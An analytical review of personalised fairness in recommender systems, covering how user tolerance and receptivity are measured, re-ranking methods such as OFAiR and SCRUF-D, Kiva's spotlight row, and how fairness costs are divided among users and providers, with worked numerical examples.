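Paying for a choice reveals a person's tolerance only as well as they understand the options. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), people picked lotteries from lists sorted by two algorithms. One sorted the lists to suit them, and the other sorted partly to save the platform money. After ten rounds with each, people could pay to change their chances of getting either algorithm in the final rounds. On average they paid extra for the better one, and the amounts varied widely,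 but how much a person paid had little to do with how much they stood to gain. If people can't price an algorithm that affects their own winnings, they will probably find it harder to price one that affects strangers.

Users' choices on a live service are also an imperfect measure of tolerance. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, a quarter of users tried a control for switching between algorithms, but measured differences between the algorithms' lists did not directly predict which algorithm they chose.

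Researchers can partly check a measure of tolerance by measuring the same attitude in two ways. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) infers what people care about in a data-sharing scheme from their choices, and also has them rank the scheme's seven features directly. If a listener's stated threshold agrees with their choices that involve giving something up, the researcher can have more confidence in both. If they disagree, either could be misleading, because the choices may reflect weakness of will and the statement may be an attempt to look good.

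### Tolerance or ignorance?

A listener who accepts a list with an exposure gap of 0.4 may not know about the gap. To find out, a researcher can have listeners choose among lists without exposure information, ask them to guess what share of exposure small artists get, then reveal the true share and have them choose again. A listener who knew about the gap from the start and accepted the list both times has shown tolerance, whereas one who guessed that small artists got half and rejected the list after learning the true share had first accepted it without knowing about the gap.

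One change of mind is not proof, because a person's answers vary from one time to the next. A listener with a threshold of 0.5 and k = 10 would accept almost any list before learning about exposure, and would then reject a gap of 0.4 about 27% of the time, even though it is below the threshold. Each listener therefore needs to repeat the choices both before and after learning about exposure. A comparison group that repeats them without this information would show how many people change their answers anyway.

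The information could also create the attitude that the researcher wants to measure. Listeners may infer from the word "gap" that they are supposed to object. A neutral version would state the shares that large and small artists receive, explain why people disagree about whether these should be equal, and leave out the word "unfair".

Some people may prefer not to know how unequal exposure is. The researcher could hide the exposure figures behind a button, with no penalty for pressing it, and compare listeners who press it with those who don't. If those who avoided the figures reject large gaps once they have to see them, their earlier acceptance depended on not seeing the figures, and a service should not count it as tolerance.

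## How does a recommender act on individual tolerance, and with what results?

Existing recommenders act on a receptivity score, a fairness setting, or a user's decision to look at one part of the page. They don't act on tolerance in the strict sense because researchers haven't yet measured it in these systems' users. In tests, adjusting the amount of fairness to how varied a person's past choices are has brought little benefit. Other approaches have worked better, such as promoting neglected items only on the attributes where a person's choices already vary, or showing those items in a part of the page that users can ignore.

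### A bonus that grows with receptivity

At each step, Liu and Burke's re-ranker adds the remaining candidate with the highest score to the list:

score = relevance + λ × receptivity × provider preference

Everything after the plus sign is a bonus given only to items whose provider is not yet on the list. The weight λ is the same for all users. Receptivity is the entropy of the user's past choices, and provider preference is how strongly the service's operator wants to promote a given provider. By default, all providers have equal preference, so if there are two, each has a preference of 0.5.

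Suppose λ is 0.4 and the list already contains a song from a large label. The large label's next song has a relevance of 0.80, and the best song from a small label has 0.70. For a listener who has divided their ratings equally between the two labels, receptivity is 0.693 and the bonus is 0.4 × 0.693 × 0.5, or 0.139. This raises the small label's song to 0.839, so the recommender adds it to the list. For a listener who has given one label 90% of their ratings, receptivity is 0.325 and the bonus is only 0.065. The small label's song then scores 0.765, and the recommender adds the large label's song instead. With these numbers, the recommender adds the small label's song only for listeners whose receptivity is above 0.5.

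The personal score determines only how much pressure one listener gets compared with another. The service still sets the total pressure through λ, and if it raised λ above about 0.62, the second listener would also get the small label's song. But listeners who have rated only one label have zero receptivity, so they never get a bonus item, however high λ is.

Liu and Burke compare this with a uniform version, which sets receptivity to 1 for all users. In the example, this version would lift the small label's song to 0.90 for both listeners. In *Personalized Fairness-aware Re-ranking for Microlending*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2019) later rewrote the rule as a weighted average, with weight λ on relevance and 1 − λ on the bonus. A higher λ then means less fairness, so λ is easy to misread when comparing the two papers.

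### Why the uniform version covered more providers

The main test measured how many providers appeared at least once in an average list of ten. Liu and Burke raised λ until each version had lost 5% of its nDCG, then compared their coverage. They chose 5% partly because people rate films inconsistently, so a drop that small may not be a real loss.

On FilmTrust, a set of ratings by 1,508 film viewers, lists from the most accurate of four base recommenders covered an average of 44.64% of the ten providers. The uniform re-ranker raised this to 69.17%, or about 6.9 providers per list, and the personalised one raised it to 64.57%, or about 6.5. The uniform re-ranker also covered more providers than the personalised one with the other three base recommenders, and with all four on a larger set of film ratings, where the difference was under two percentage points.

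Liu and Burke say they expected the lower coverage because the personalised version adjusts recommendations less for users with low receptivity. That would explain lower coverage at the same λ, but not at the same loss of nDCG, because the personalised version had a higher λ in all of those comparisons and could compensate by adjusting recommendations more for receptive users.

A likelier explanation is that the receptivity scores in this test were mostly noise, since Liu and Burke had assigned the films to invented providers at random. Suppose that adding one provider to a viewer's list lowers nDCG by 0.01, adding a second lowers it by another 0.02, and adding a third by another 0.04. Giving two such viewers two extra providers each lowers their combined nDCG by 0.06. If a meaningless score instead gives one viewer three and the other one, the combined loss is 0.08. Uneven treatment reduces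 the loss only if the score identifies viewers whose nDCG falls less when providers are added.

The results on Kiva, where the providers were real regions of the world, fit this explanation. The original recommendations covered 34.06% of the eight regions, and Oceania got 0.2% of the places in the lists although it had 2.0% of the loan categories. At a 5% loss of nDCG, the two versions of the re-ranker covered 69.16% and 69.80% of regions, a difference of one region in about every twenty lists. Liu and Burke report that the personalised version had a slight advantage at most settings of λ, so with real providers the score no longer did harm but helped very little.

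Coverage is also a poor test of whether personalisation works, because the personal score is meant to keep recommendations from getting much worse for users with narrow tastes. Liu and Burke report only the average loss of nDCG, not the loss for those users. The uniform version could cover more providers and still make a few users' lists much worse.

Ayiku and colleagues recommend adapting the amount of variety to each user, but a service that does this also has to account for the recommender it uses. On their music data, as variety increased, the rate at which lists contained the listener's next choice fell steadily under one standard model, but rose and then levelled off under another. A limit on variety estimated with one model may therefore be wrong for another.

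### Promoting neglected items where a person's choices vary

Sonboli and colleagues use a separate receptivity score for each feature of an item, such as a loan's region or economic sector. Their method, OFAiR, subtracts a penalty from a candidate's relevance if it resembles the items already on the list. Resemblance counts more on features where the user's past choices vary, and 100 times as much on values that the service wants to protect as on other values.

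Suppose a lender's receptivity is 1.0 for sector and 0.1 for region, and the list so far contains one loan, for agriculture in Africa. Education is a protected sector. The method then gives these similarities between the candidates and the loan on the list:

| Candidate | Similarity | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture in Africa | 1.00 | Full penalty |
| Agriculture in Asia | 0.91 | Almost full penalty |
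| Food in Africa | 0.09 | Small penalty |
| Education in Africa | 0.01 | Almost no penalty |
| Education in Asia | 0.00 | No penalty |

Moving the agriculture loan to Asia barely helps it, because this lender's choices vary little by region. Moving it to another sector helps a lot, and moving it to a protected sector helps most. But the low score for region doesn't restrict the lender's list to African loans, because an education loan in Asia gets no penalty. Only its lower predicted relevance can keep it off the list.

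The formula measures similarity as a proportion, so the user's overall level of receptivity cancels out, a consequence the paper doesn't discuss. For example, a lender with scores of 1.0 and 0.1 gets the same similarities as one with 0.5 and 0.05. OFAiR therefore personalises which kind of item it promotes but not how much, and it promotes items as strongly to a lender with low scores on every feature as to one with high scores.

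Sonboli and colleagues tested the method on their Kiva data. They protected five loan purposes and 23 countries, each of which made up less than 1% of the training data. The table gives the share of protected loans in lists of ten, at three levels of nDCG loss.

| Method | 1% loss | 2% loss | 3% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Burke's uniform re-ranker | 12.06% | 12.09% | 12.12% |
| Liu and Burke's personalised re-ranker | 12.07% | 12.08% | 12.09% |
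| Penalty for similarity, no weights | 12.22% | 12.67% | 13.08% |
| With receptivity weights only | 12.83% | 13.29% | 12.66% |
| With fairness weights only | 14.00% | 15.14% | 17.03% |
| OFAiR (both kinds of weight) | 16.76% | 20.14% | 22.81% |

Receptivity weights had almost no effect alone, because a list can become more varied without including any neglected loans. Combined with fairness weights, they raised the protected share by 5.8 percentage points at a 3% loss. The pattern was similar on film data, where OFAiR reached 41.34% at the same loss, compared with 35.85% for fairness weights alone. Sonboli and colleagues call the gains on Kiva "somewhat disappointing" in absolute terms. Based on the percentages in the table, the number of protected loans in a list of ten rose from about 1.2 to between 1.7 and 2.3.

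These gains may not come from personalisation, because the test compared personal weights only with no weights. Many lenders' choices varied widely by country and sector, the two features with protected values, so giving every lender the average lender's weights would also have directed the method toward those features. If that had worked equally well, the individual scores would have contributed nothing. Shuffling the scores among lenders and rerunning the test would be an easy way to check.

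Liu and Burke's re-rankers did poorly in Sonboli and colleagues' test, but this is consistent with Liu and Burke's earlier results because the two papers measured different things. Liu and Burke's bonus ends as soon as a provider has one item on the list, which suits a service that wants eight regions to appear at least once. Sonboli and colleagues' test aimed to raise the share of a protected group. There, most of the available bonus disappears once the list contains a single protected loan, whereas OFAiR has no such cutoff.

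For some countries and sectors on Kiva, none of the algorithms improved exposure, because those loans were rarely among the 200 candidates the re-ranker received.

### Spotify's adaptive policy

Mehrotra and colleagues also let fairness vary between users, but based it on fairness affinity, or how well each listener responds to fair playlists compared with relevant ones. Their adaptive policy gives more weight to fairness for listeners with a higher affinity. In their slides, Mehrotra and Carterette compare this policy with four rules that treat all listeners alike. In the table, "artist diversity" is the fairness score of the playlists, and the change in satisfaction is relative to the first rule.

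| Rule | Loss of artist diversity | Loss of relevance | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Artist diversity only | 0% | 57.7% | −32.2% |
| Fixed mix, with 70% of the weight on relevance | 42.7% | 9.8% | −10.2% |
| Guaranteed relevance of at least 0.7 | 51.7% | 7.8% | +4.4% |
| Adaptive policy | 15.0% | 21.2% | +12.1% |

The adaptive policy kept most of the possible diversity and had the highest satisfaction, although it gave up more predicted relevance than the fixed mix. Satisfaction can be higher even when predicted relevance is lower, because predicted relevance is only an estimate of what people will enjoy. The rule that guaranteed a minimum relevance also raised satisfaction without using information about anyone's affinity, so personalisation can explain only part of the improvement.

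Strong dislike of diversity among a minority of listeners could explain why a policy that follows listeners' preferences produces such diverse playlists, even though diversity alone lowered average satisfaction by a third. Suppose 40% of listeners are satisfied with 70% of relevant playlists but only 10% of diverse ones, while the other 60% are satisfied with 50% of relevant playlists and 56% of diverse ones. Giving everyone diverse playlists instead of relevant ones lowers average satisfaction from 58% to about 38%. Giving each group the kind it prefers raises the average to about 62%, and most listeners get diverse playlists. A single rule based on the average would give everyone relevant playlists.

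*Fairness in Ranking* cites the result as another counterexample to the general assumption that fairness must reduce relevance or satisfaction. I would put it more cautiously, because the figures are estimated from past listening, not from a live trial of the policy.

Selecting the better option for each person can also inflate such estimates. Suppose a listener likes each kind of playlist half the time and has tried ten of each. One kind will usually score better by chance, and the better-scoring kind will on average seem to satisfy the listener about 59% of the time. A policy that picks it would appear to raise satisfaction by nearly a fifth, though actual satisfaction would stay the same. To avoid this, researchers need to estimate affinity from one part of the records and test the policy on another, or run the policy live.

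### Models that take a fairness setting

The systems described so far compute a score for each user. Two newer ones instead accept a fairness requirement as an input, so an operator or user can change it without retraining the model. Both address fairness to users. They affect how a listener's gender or age influences recommendations, but provide no guarantees for artists.

In *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* (Zhu, Zhang and Yang, 2024), each user's fairness requirement is a list of attributes that the recommender should ignore. One user might name gender, and another age and occupation. Some earlier systems trained a separate filter or model for every combination of attributes, which means seven for three attributes and 1,023 for ten.

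Their model, AFRL, starts from a user's embedding, the list of numbers in which a recommender summarises a person's tastes. It works in three steps:

1. It extracts a separate embedding for each attribute, which should contain the information about that attribute and nothing else.
2. It extracts one more embedding that keeps the person's tastes but reveals as little as possible about any attribute.
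3. It blanks out the embeddings of the attributes the user has named and merges the rest into a new summary, which the recommender uses as usual.

To check the result, Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the attributes from the new summary. They scored it by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the groups. With one base recommender on film ratings, the AUC for gender fell from 0.755 to 0.554, and nDCG fell by 2.4%. When the model hid gender, age and occupation together, the average AUC was 0.546 and nDCG fell by 3.8%. A rival method, PFRec, hid the three attributes slightly better, with an AUC of 0.517, but reduced nDCG by 27%.

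On advertising data from the shopping site Taobao, the AUC for gender was still 0.594 with the same base recommender. Asking the system to ignore gender would therefore reduce the influence of gender on a user's recommendations, but would not guarantee removing it.

AFRL lets a person choose which attributes matter but not how much influence to accept from them. Cofair, the system in *Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026), addresses the second choice by producing five fairness levels from a single round of training. All levels share one component that captures a user's general tastes, and each adds a small component that adjusts the embedding. During training, a second network is trained to predict the user's gender, and the system learns to make that prediction harder at each successive level. The system is also penalized whenever a stricter level would make any individual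 user's gender easier to predict.

Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the recommendations that men and women receive. From the first level to the fifth, the gap fell from 0.271 to 0.189 (30%), and nDCG fell from 0.2015 to 0.1913 (5.1%). Most of the nDCG loss came between levels four and five, as level four had already narrowed the gap by 25% and lowered nDCG by only 1.4%. An operator with a fairness threshold of 0.21 could therefore choose level four.

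No real users set these levels. Zhu and colleagues drew requirements at random during training and then tested each combination on all users, while Chen and colleagues chose the levels themselves. Their experiments show that a model's recommendations can follow different settings, but not that people want different settings, understand them, or would be happier with the resulting lists.

Cofair's levels would also be hard to offer as a personal choice. The gap between men and women is measured across the whole population, so one woman can't close it by choosing level five. If men and women tended to choose different levels, the gap could differ from all five that Chen and colleagues measured. A user can reasonably ask a service to make less use of their gender, but the operator has to decide how large a gap between groups to allow.

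Unlike the other two studies, Khan and colleagues' slider study had real listeners set the levels. The system passed their settings to a GPT model as numbers, with instructions on what the numbers meant. For example, a popularity setting of 0 to 10 meant that the model should recommend only very niche or obscure tracks. The researchers studied how fair and controllable the system felt, but not how closely its lists followed the sliders. The other two studies did measure the effect of a setting.

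### A separate row on Kiva

A service can also leave the choice to users without asking them to adjust a setting. In *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation*, Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues describe a live test on Kiva, whose page shows loans in themed rows. One row is personalised, and others contain, for example, loans that are almost funded or that come from countries the lender has supported before.

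Most loans on Kiva reach their target within four days. The rest attract little money until their deadline approaches, usually after 30 days. Kiva wanted to make funding times more equal, so it added a row called "Spotlighted by Kiva" for loans in this slow middle period. Each day, statistical models estimated how likely every loan was to miss its target that day. The system drew 100 loans at random, favouring those at high risk, and put the 20 at highest risk in the row.

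The test ran for 20 days in 2021. Some visitors saw the new row in second place, just below the personalised one. Others saw the usual row there, which offered loans to groups of borrowers and was the second most successful on the page. Burke and colleagues found that logged-in users added loans to their baskets 38% more often from the new row than from the row it replaced, and anonymous visitors 126% more often. The anonymous rate rose from a much lower base, since many of these visitors are only looking around. The other nine rows showed no statistically significant change.

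Burke and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy may be partly an artifact of testing on historical data. This is plausible because such tests usually count unseen loans as unwanted, so any re-ranker that promotes neglected loans will appear to make lists worse. In the live test, lenders could respond to those loans directly, and many added them to their baskets.

But the test didn't require anyone to give up relevant recommendations, because the personalised row stayed at the top and the row that disappeared was ordered by popularity, not by the lender's tastes. The result shows that Kiva could show neglected loans on its page without visibly harming lenders, but not what would have happened if it had put those loans into the personalised row, as a re-ranker would. Seputis and colleagues' guarantees to producers did change the lists and made longer lists less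 useful, although moderate guarantees could improve business results by moving exposure away from producers who already had plenty.

The presentation may also explain part of the large increases. "Spotlighted by Kiva" sounds like an endorsement, the row was new, and it replaced loans that are often larger and go to groups instead of individuals. A control row with the same title and randomly chosen loans would have separated the appeal of the neglected loans from that of the label. Kiva's lenders also come to the site to help people, and Burke and colleagues expected them to be receptive, so a music service could not count on the same response.

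The test also didn't measure whether the fairness goal was met. Adding a loan to a basket is only a step toward funding it, and the paper doesn't report whether the spotlighted loans reached their targets sooner. Kiva estimated that promoting such loans could fund an additional 2,000 a year, but this was a forecast.

The most useful lesson for personal fairness is that lenders could decide for themselves whether to use the row. A lender who supports only farmers in Kenya could scroll past it and find the other rows unchanged. A lender who wanted to help overlooked borrowers could use it at once, even with no lending history. Kiva didn't need a receptivity score, and showing the row to a lender who didn't want it would have wasted only some space on the page.

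Self-selection also gives better evidence of receptivity than lending histories do, because the service knows it offered the loans. Kiva could check whether the same lenders return to the row month after month, which would suggest a lasting difference between people. The published results are averages, so they can't show whether many lenders used the row occasionally or a few used it constantly. Ignoring the row would not be evidence of tolerance, since lenders may not know that its loans are struggling.

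Kiva kept the spotlight row after the test but did not guarantee it a place on the page. An algorithm normally selects ten of about 20 possible rows for each page, favouring those from which people add the most loans, and the same rule applies to the spotlight row. If lenders add fewer loans from it, the algorithm will show it less often, and the borrowers who were already waiting longest will lose exposure.

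## Who bears the cost when some users are spared?

Kiva could show neglected loans without changing anyone's personal recommendations because its page had room for another row. In a list limited to ten items, adding one means removing another. If a re-ranker puts fewer small providers in one person's list, it has to put more in other people's lists, or small providers lose exposure.

Farastu and colleagues assume that the designer's rule for provider fairness fixes the total cost of fairness across all users, so any cost one user avoids falls on other users. They grant that this assumption may be too strong, but argue that without it providers lose instead. If an algorithm already achieves as much provider fairness as possible for what users give up, lowering the total cost to users reduces fairness for providers.

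Suppose a service must give small providers six places across three users' lists, with at most four in any one list. Each place lowers the usefulness of Ana's list by 0.1, Ben's by 0.2 and Cara's by 0.5. If each list includes two of these places, the total loss is 1.6, of which 1.0 falls on Cara. If Ana's list includes four, Ben's two and Cara's none, the total loss is only 0.8, and small providers still get six places.

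In this example, the provider rule fixes the number of places but not the total cost to users. Sparing Cara raises Ana's cost from 0.2 to 0.4 but lowers Cara's by five times as much. Users as a whole can gain because the equal split was inefficient. Once the service has found the split with the lowest total cost, Farastu and colleagues' argument applies in full. Any further relief for Ana must then either raise Ben and Cara's combined cost by more than it lowers hers or take places from small providers.

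### When does it pay to look inflexible?

Dividing the burden of fairness to minimise the total loss in recommendation quality favours users who appear least flexible, which gives users a reason to appear inflexible. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has a related concept called bossiness. An allocation method is bossy if someone can report different preferences and change what others receive without changing what they receive themselves.

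Farastu and colleagues argue that this strict form does not arise in recommenders, because people who misrepresent their tastes get worse recommendations. They therefore define a relaxed version, ε-bossiness, in which a user poses as inflexible by presenting a falsely narrow profile, accepting some loss from it to avoid a larger loss from the fairness rule.

Ana would avoid a cost of 0.4 by pretending to have narrower tastes. If the narrower profile made her recommendations worse by 0.15, she would come out 0.25 ahead, but if it made them worse by 0.5, she would do better to be honest. If she pretends and the service treats her profile as genuine, it gives her no small-provider places, Ben four and Cara two. The total cost is then 1.8, which is higher than under the equal split. Ben and Cara are together 1.4 worse off, while Ana gains 0.25 if her recommendations worsen by only 0.15.

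People with varied tastes have the most to gain from pretending to have narrow ones, since they carry the largest fairness burden, but a narrow profile would probably also make their recommendations worse than anyone else's. How hard it is to pretend depends on how the service measures receptivity. If it uses an entropy score based on plays, a listener with 50 plays from a large label and 50 from a small one would need 400 more plays from the large label to look like someone who chooses it nine times out of ten. Opening a new account would be much easier, because its entropy would start at zero.

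Good evidence shows that people adapt their behaviour to recommenders. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a custom music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. Participants told that it mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it mainly tracked listening time. Nearly half said they tried to influence recommendations on the platforms they normally use, and some kept several accounts for different moods.

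The participants mainly wanted recommendations that suited them better. They weren't trying to avoid a fairness rule, and most users probably don't know when one applies to them. But some said they ignored content they liked so that the platform wouldn't recommend too much of it. A listener who does this with lesser-known artists will appear less receptive to those artists than they really are, which may unintentionally shift the burden of a fairness rule to other users.

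In *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2023) also use "bossy" for users who simply have narrow, mainstream tastes. The profile of someone like Cara may look just like the one Ana invents, so a service that relies on profiles has to spare both or neither.

### Minimum contributions and caps

A service could drop personal adjustment, but Farastu and colleagues doubt it could do so completely, because the underlying recommender may already have learned how each user feels about the protected items. They also suggest requiring a minimum contribution from every user, or limiting how much any one user can lose. The table compares these remedies in the example, listing the places for Ana, Ben and Cara in that order. Ana's false profile makes her appear to lose 0.6 for each place, and the totals leave out what she loses by using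 that profile.

| Rule | Ana is honest | Ana poses |
|---|---|---|
| Two places each | 2, 2, 2 (cost 1.6) | 2, 2, 2 (cost 1.6) |
| At most four places each | 4, 2, 0 (cost 0.8) | 0, 4, 2 (cost 1.8) |
| At least one and at most four | 4, 1, 1 (cost 1.1) | 1, 4, 1 (cost 1.4) |
| At most four, and no loss above 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 (cost 0.8) | 0, 2, 1 (cost 0.9), three places short |

A minimum of one place adds 0.3 to the total cost if Ana is honest and saves 0.4 if she poses, so it lowers the expected cost if the chance that she poses is above about 43%. She still has an incentive to pose, because posing spares her a cost of 0.3. Only a minimum of two would remove that incentive, and that is the same as the uniform quota. Farastu and colleagues add that users who always see one poorly matched item may learn to ignore it, so the provider would get a place in the list but little attention.

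A cap on losses protects Ben and Cara, because neither has to give up more than 0.5 when Ana poses. But together they can then take only three places, so small providers lose half of what the service owed them. Farastu and colleagues note in their slides that an upper bound limits how far a bossy user can shift the burden. In the example, the cap limits the burden on other users but moves the rest to providers.

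The slides leave open whether a lower or an upper bound would work better on Kiva. The example suggests that the choice depends on whom the service most needs to protect. The minimum secures all six places but lets Ben lose 0.8, while the cap spares Ben but leaves providers with fewer places.

Farastu and colleagues cite *FairRec* as a method that caps individual losses, but its guarantee to users is weaker than a cap. The algorithm makes a fixed number of copies of each item, and users take turns receiving their best remaining item. If the copies run out before the lists are full, each list is filled with that user's best remaining items, with no limit on copies. The resulting lists are "envy-free up to one item", meaning that no user would prefer another's list to their own if the best item were removed from the other list.

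This limits how much worse a person's list can be than other people's, but not how much the person loses. If two users with the same tastes both get terrible lists, neither envies the other. Aird and colleagues point out that a user with unique tastes can also get poor recommendations without preferring anyone else's. A jazz fan whose list contains no good jazz won't envy people whose lists are full of pop. A minimum nDCG for every user, as in *FairSort*, is closer to a true cap on loss. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022), from the *FairRec* team, adds a step that swaps lists between users who envy each other. It reports better results for users while keeping the same guarantees, but it still judges each user's list against other users' lists.

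If total exposure is fixed, popular producers have to give some up, and a cap on users' losses does not protect them. The *FairRec* experiments also measured this loss. Compared with recommending by relevance alone, producers lost up to about 20% of their exposure on average, counting those that gained exposure as having lost nothing.

### Giving priority to the worst off

A service could also take into account how well it serves each person to begin with. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, choose the lists that maximise

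welfare = (1 − λ) × Σ f(usefulness to each user) + λ × Σ f(exposure of each item)

The weight λ sets how much items count compared with users. The function f rises more and more slowly, so a small improvement counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. f can be a logarithm, but other functions favour the worst off more strongly.

Suppose the recommender handles Ana's unusual taste badly, so that before any fairness rule her list is worth 0.6 to her, while Ben's and Cara's are worth 2.0 each. The split with the smallest total loss would leave Ana with 0.2. If the welfare function uses logarithms and small providers still get six places, it gives Ana two places, Ben four and Cara none. Ana then keeps 0.4 and Ben 1.2. The total loss rises from 0.8 to 1.0, but Ana, who already has the worst list, no longer bears the heaviest burden for being receptive. This matters because the listeners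 who would most readily accept lesser-known artists may be the ones who already get poor recommendations because of popularity bias.

Do and colleagues prove that this method leaves no way to help the worse-off users or items without reducing the total or harming the other side. They tested it on the listening histories of about 1,900 Last.fm users, treating the estimated preferences as correct. With logarithms, it served the worst-off 10% and 25% of users about as well as *FairRec* did at the same level of inequality between items, and it was more useful to users in total.

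Giving strong priority to the worst-off users can greatly reduce the total benefit to all users. In another test, Do and colleagues recommended about 13,000 Twitter users to one another as possible mutual followers. The strictest setting they report more than doubled the combined benefit of the worst-off 10%, from 120 to 280, but cut the total benefit across all users by more than 60%.

The welfare function sets no cap on any user's loss and no floor for any provider, though it makes extreme losses less likely. It can also reward users who pretend to be badly served, because it gives priority to people whose recommendations appear poor. Ana might appear even worse off than she was by skipping songs she liked. Do and colleagues acknowledge that platforms have only proxies for preferences, such as clicks and likes, and that their method depends on comparing benefits between people.

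### Spreading the burden over time

*FairRec* and the method from Do and colleagues calculate everyone's lists at once, but real users arrive one at a time. Aird and colleagues point out that lists calculated in advance may not produce fair results in practice. If the users who enjoy foreign films rarely log in, the lists that promote those films will mostly go unseen.

Their system, SCRUF-D, responds to each arrival. It has a separate software component, called an agent, for each fairness concern, such as the exposure of loans to Africa. The agent scores how well recent lists have met its target, from 0 to 1. When a lender arrives, one version of the system picks an agent by lottery, with

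chance of selection ∝ (1 − recent fairness score) × lender's receptivity

The system then combines the chosen agent's scores for the items with the recommender's. In the researchers' worked example, the recommender has three-quarters of the weight. An agent for health loans raises one health loan's score from 0.3 to 0.475, which moves it ahead of a clothing loan whose score falls from 0.6 to 0.45. By the time the third lender arrives, all the targets have been met, so that lender gets an unaltered list. How much a person's list is altered therefore depends partly on when they arrive. The differences may even out for people who visit often, but not for someone who visits once.

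Aird and colleagues warn that, depending on how the system uses receptivity, bossy users may escape the burden of fairness while more tolerant ones bear it. The lottery they tested largely avoids this problem. Suppose African and large loans are equally far behind their targets. A lender whose receptivity is 0.9 to African loans and 0.3 to large ones has a 75% chance of getting the agent for African loans. A lender with scores of 0.3 and 0.1 has the same chance, because only the ratio between the two scores matters. Users therefore gain nothing by appearing less flexible about everything, unless their scores fall to zero, but someone who really is less flexible, like Cara, gets no relief either. A user could still use a false profile to steer the lottery away from whichever concern would burden them most.

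Matching concerns to receptive users helped in the tests on Kiva data. With the simplest way of combining scores, the lottery reached an nDCG of 0.0089, compared with 0.0080 for a version that always picked the agent furthest from its target and ignored receptivity. Provider fairness was almost identical. The ordinary recommender, with no fairness rule, scored 0.0074, so the fairness rules didn't lower average nDCG. On film data, the lottery's advantage in nDCG was about 2%, with slightly lower provider fairness. These are averages, so they can't show whether particular users repeatedly lost out.

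Aird and colleagues list an even distribution of accuracy losses among users as one concern that could have its own agent, but both agents in each of these experiments represented providers. Aird, S̆tefancová and colleagues (2024) later combined several definitions of fairness in one system. According to a 2026 blog post, *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations*, large production systems will be the harder test, and someone still has to decide which concerns get an agent. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) leaves SCRUF-D out of its comparisons because the method would have to be designed and calibrated separately for each dataset.

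### Providers have different needs too

All these methods treat a place in a list as worth the same to every small provider. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, argue that it isn't, because a new brand may mainly want people to see its products, while an established one may care more about sales. They calculate what a provider gains from a place as

gain = chance that the user sees the item × (value of being seen + relevance × value of a sale)

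Relevance here is the chance that a user who sees the item will buy it. Suppose a seller values being seen at 10 and a sale at 100, and two users are certain to see the item. Recommending it to a user with a 50% chance of buying is worth 60 to the seller, while recommending it to one with a 10% chance is worth 20. The first recommendation is worth three times as much, although both give the seller the same exposure. A seller who depends on sales therefore has their own reason to want the service to spare users who would ignore the item. For a brand that values being seen at 100 and a sale at 10, the two recommendations are worth 105 and 101, so it hardly matters which user gets the recommendation.

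Many systems don't account for such differences. For example, *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) describes a method whose default target is equal exposure for every provider, although the operator can set other targets. Tu and colleagues' algorithm, EquityRank, is instead designed to give each provider a gain proportional to an expected amount. In offline tests on four datasets, the better of its two versions also matched each provider's mix of sales and exposure to what that provider valued, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.85, compared with at most 0.32 for any rival method.

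Tu and colleagues had no data on providers' needs and drew the values at random, so their tests show that an algorithm can follow different needs, but not how much real providers' needs differ. A real platform would have to ask providers about their needs or infer them, and providers could exaggerate just as users can. Because providers' gains are meant to be proportional to the amounts they expect, a provider who doubled their stated expectation would double their claim relative to other providers. Tu and colleagues also suggest that merchants who pay higher promotional fees could expect higher returns, in which case the merchants with the least money could end up with the weakest claims.

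### A floor, a cap and room between them

A service can combine these ideas by guaranteeing providers a floor, capping each user's loss, and adjusting lists to the individual between those limits. Let xᵢ be the number of small-provider places in user i's list, cᵢ the cost of each place to that user, F the floor, L the cap and k the most such places a list can hold. The service then chooses whole numbers of places to

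minimise Σ cᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ ≥ F, cᵢxᵢ ≤ L and xᵢ ≤ k

The platform could replace the total cost with a welfare function to protect people who already get poor recommendations, or count providers' gains instead of places. It could also add a minimum contribution, which would limit what a user can save by posing to the difference between the cap and the cost of their minimum. Narrowing that gap discourages posing but leaves less room to spare people like Cara.

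The rule has a solution only if users can take enough places without anyone exceeding the cap. For Ana, Ben and Cara, with a floor of six and at most four places each, the limits are as follows:

| Cap on each user's loss | Most places for Ana, Ben and Cara | Total | Can the service reach six? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1 | 7 | Yes, with one to spare |
| 0.4 | 4, 2, 0 | 6 | Yes, in only one way |
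| 0.3 | 3, 1, 0 | 4 | No, it falls two short |

A minimum contribution can also conflict with the cap. If every user had to take at least one place and the cap were 0.4, no solution would exist, however low the floor, because a single place gives Cara a loss of 0.5.

A real platform may be unable to meet the floor even without a cap. *FairRec* calculates the highest exposure a platform can guarantee every provider by multiplying the number of users by the length of their lists, dividing by the number of providers, and rounding down. Its Last.fm data had 1,892 users and 17,632 artists. Lists of nine gave only 17,028 places, too few for every artist to appear even once. With lists of 20, the highest possible guarantee was two appearances per artist.

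Seputis and colleagues found that exposure guarantees can make longer lists much less useful, so a cap on each user's loss can also rule out an exposure floor that would otherwise be possible. If meeting a floor lowers average usefulness by at least 20%, at least one user must lose 20% or more, so a service can't combine that floor with a 10% cap.

When there is no solution, the service can raise the cap, lower the floor, or reduce the loss that each place causes users. Suppose the cap is 0.3 and the service finds small-provider items that suit Ben better, so that his loss per place falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Ana and Ben can then take three places each, which meets the floor without burdening Cara. If no such items exist, either users must accept larger losses or providers must accept fewer places, and the choice depends on whether users owe providers anything.

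## Can a fairness criterion respect different tastes without a tolerance score?

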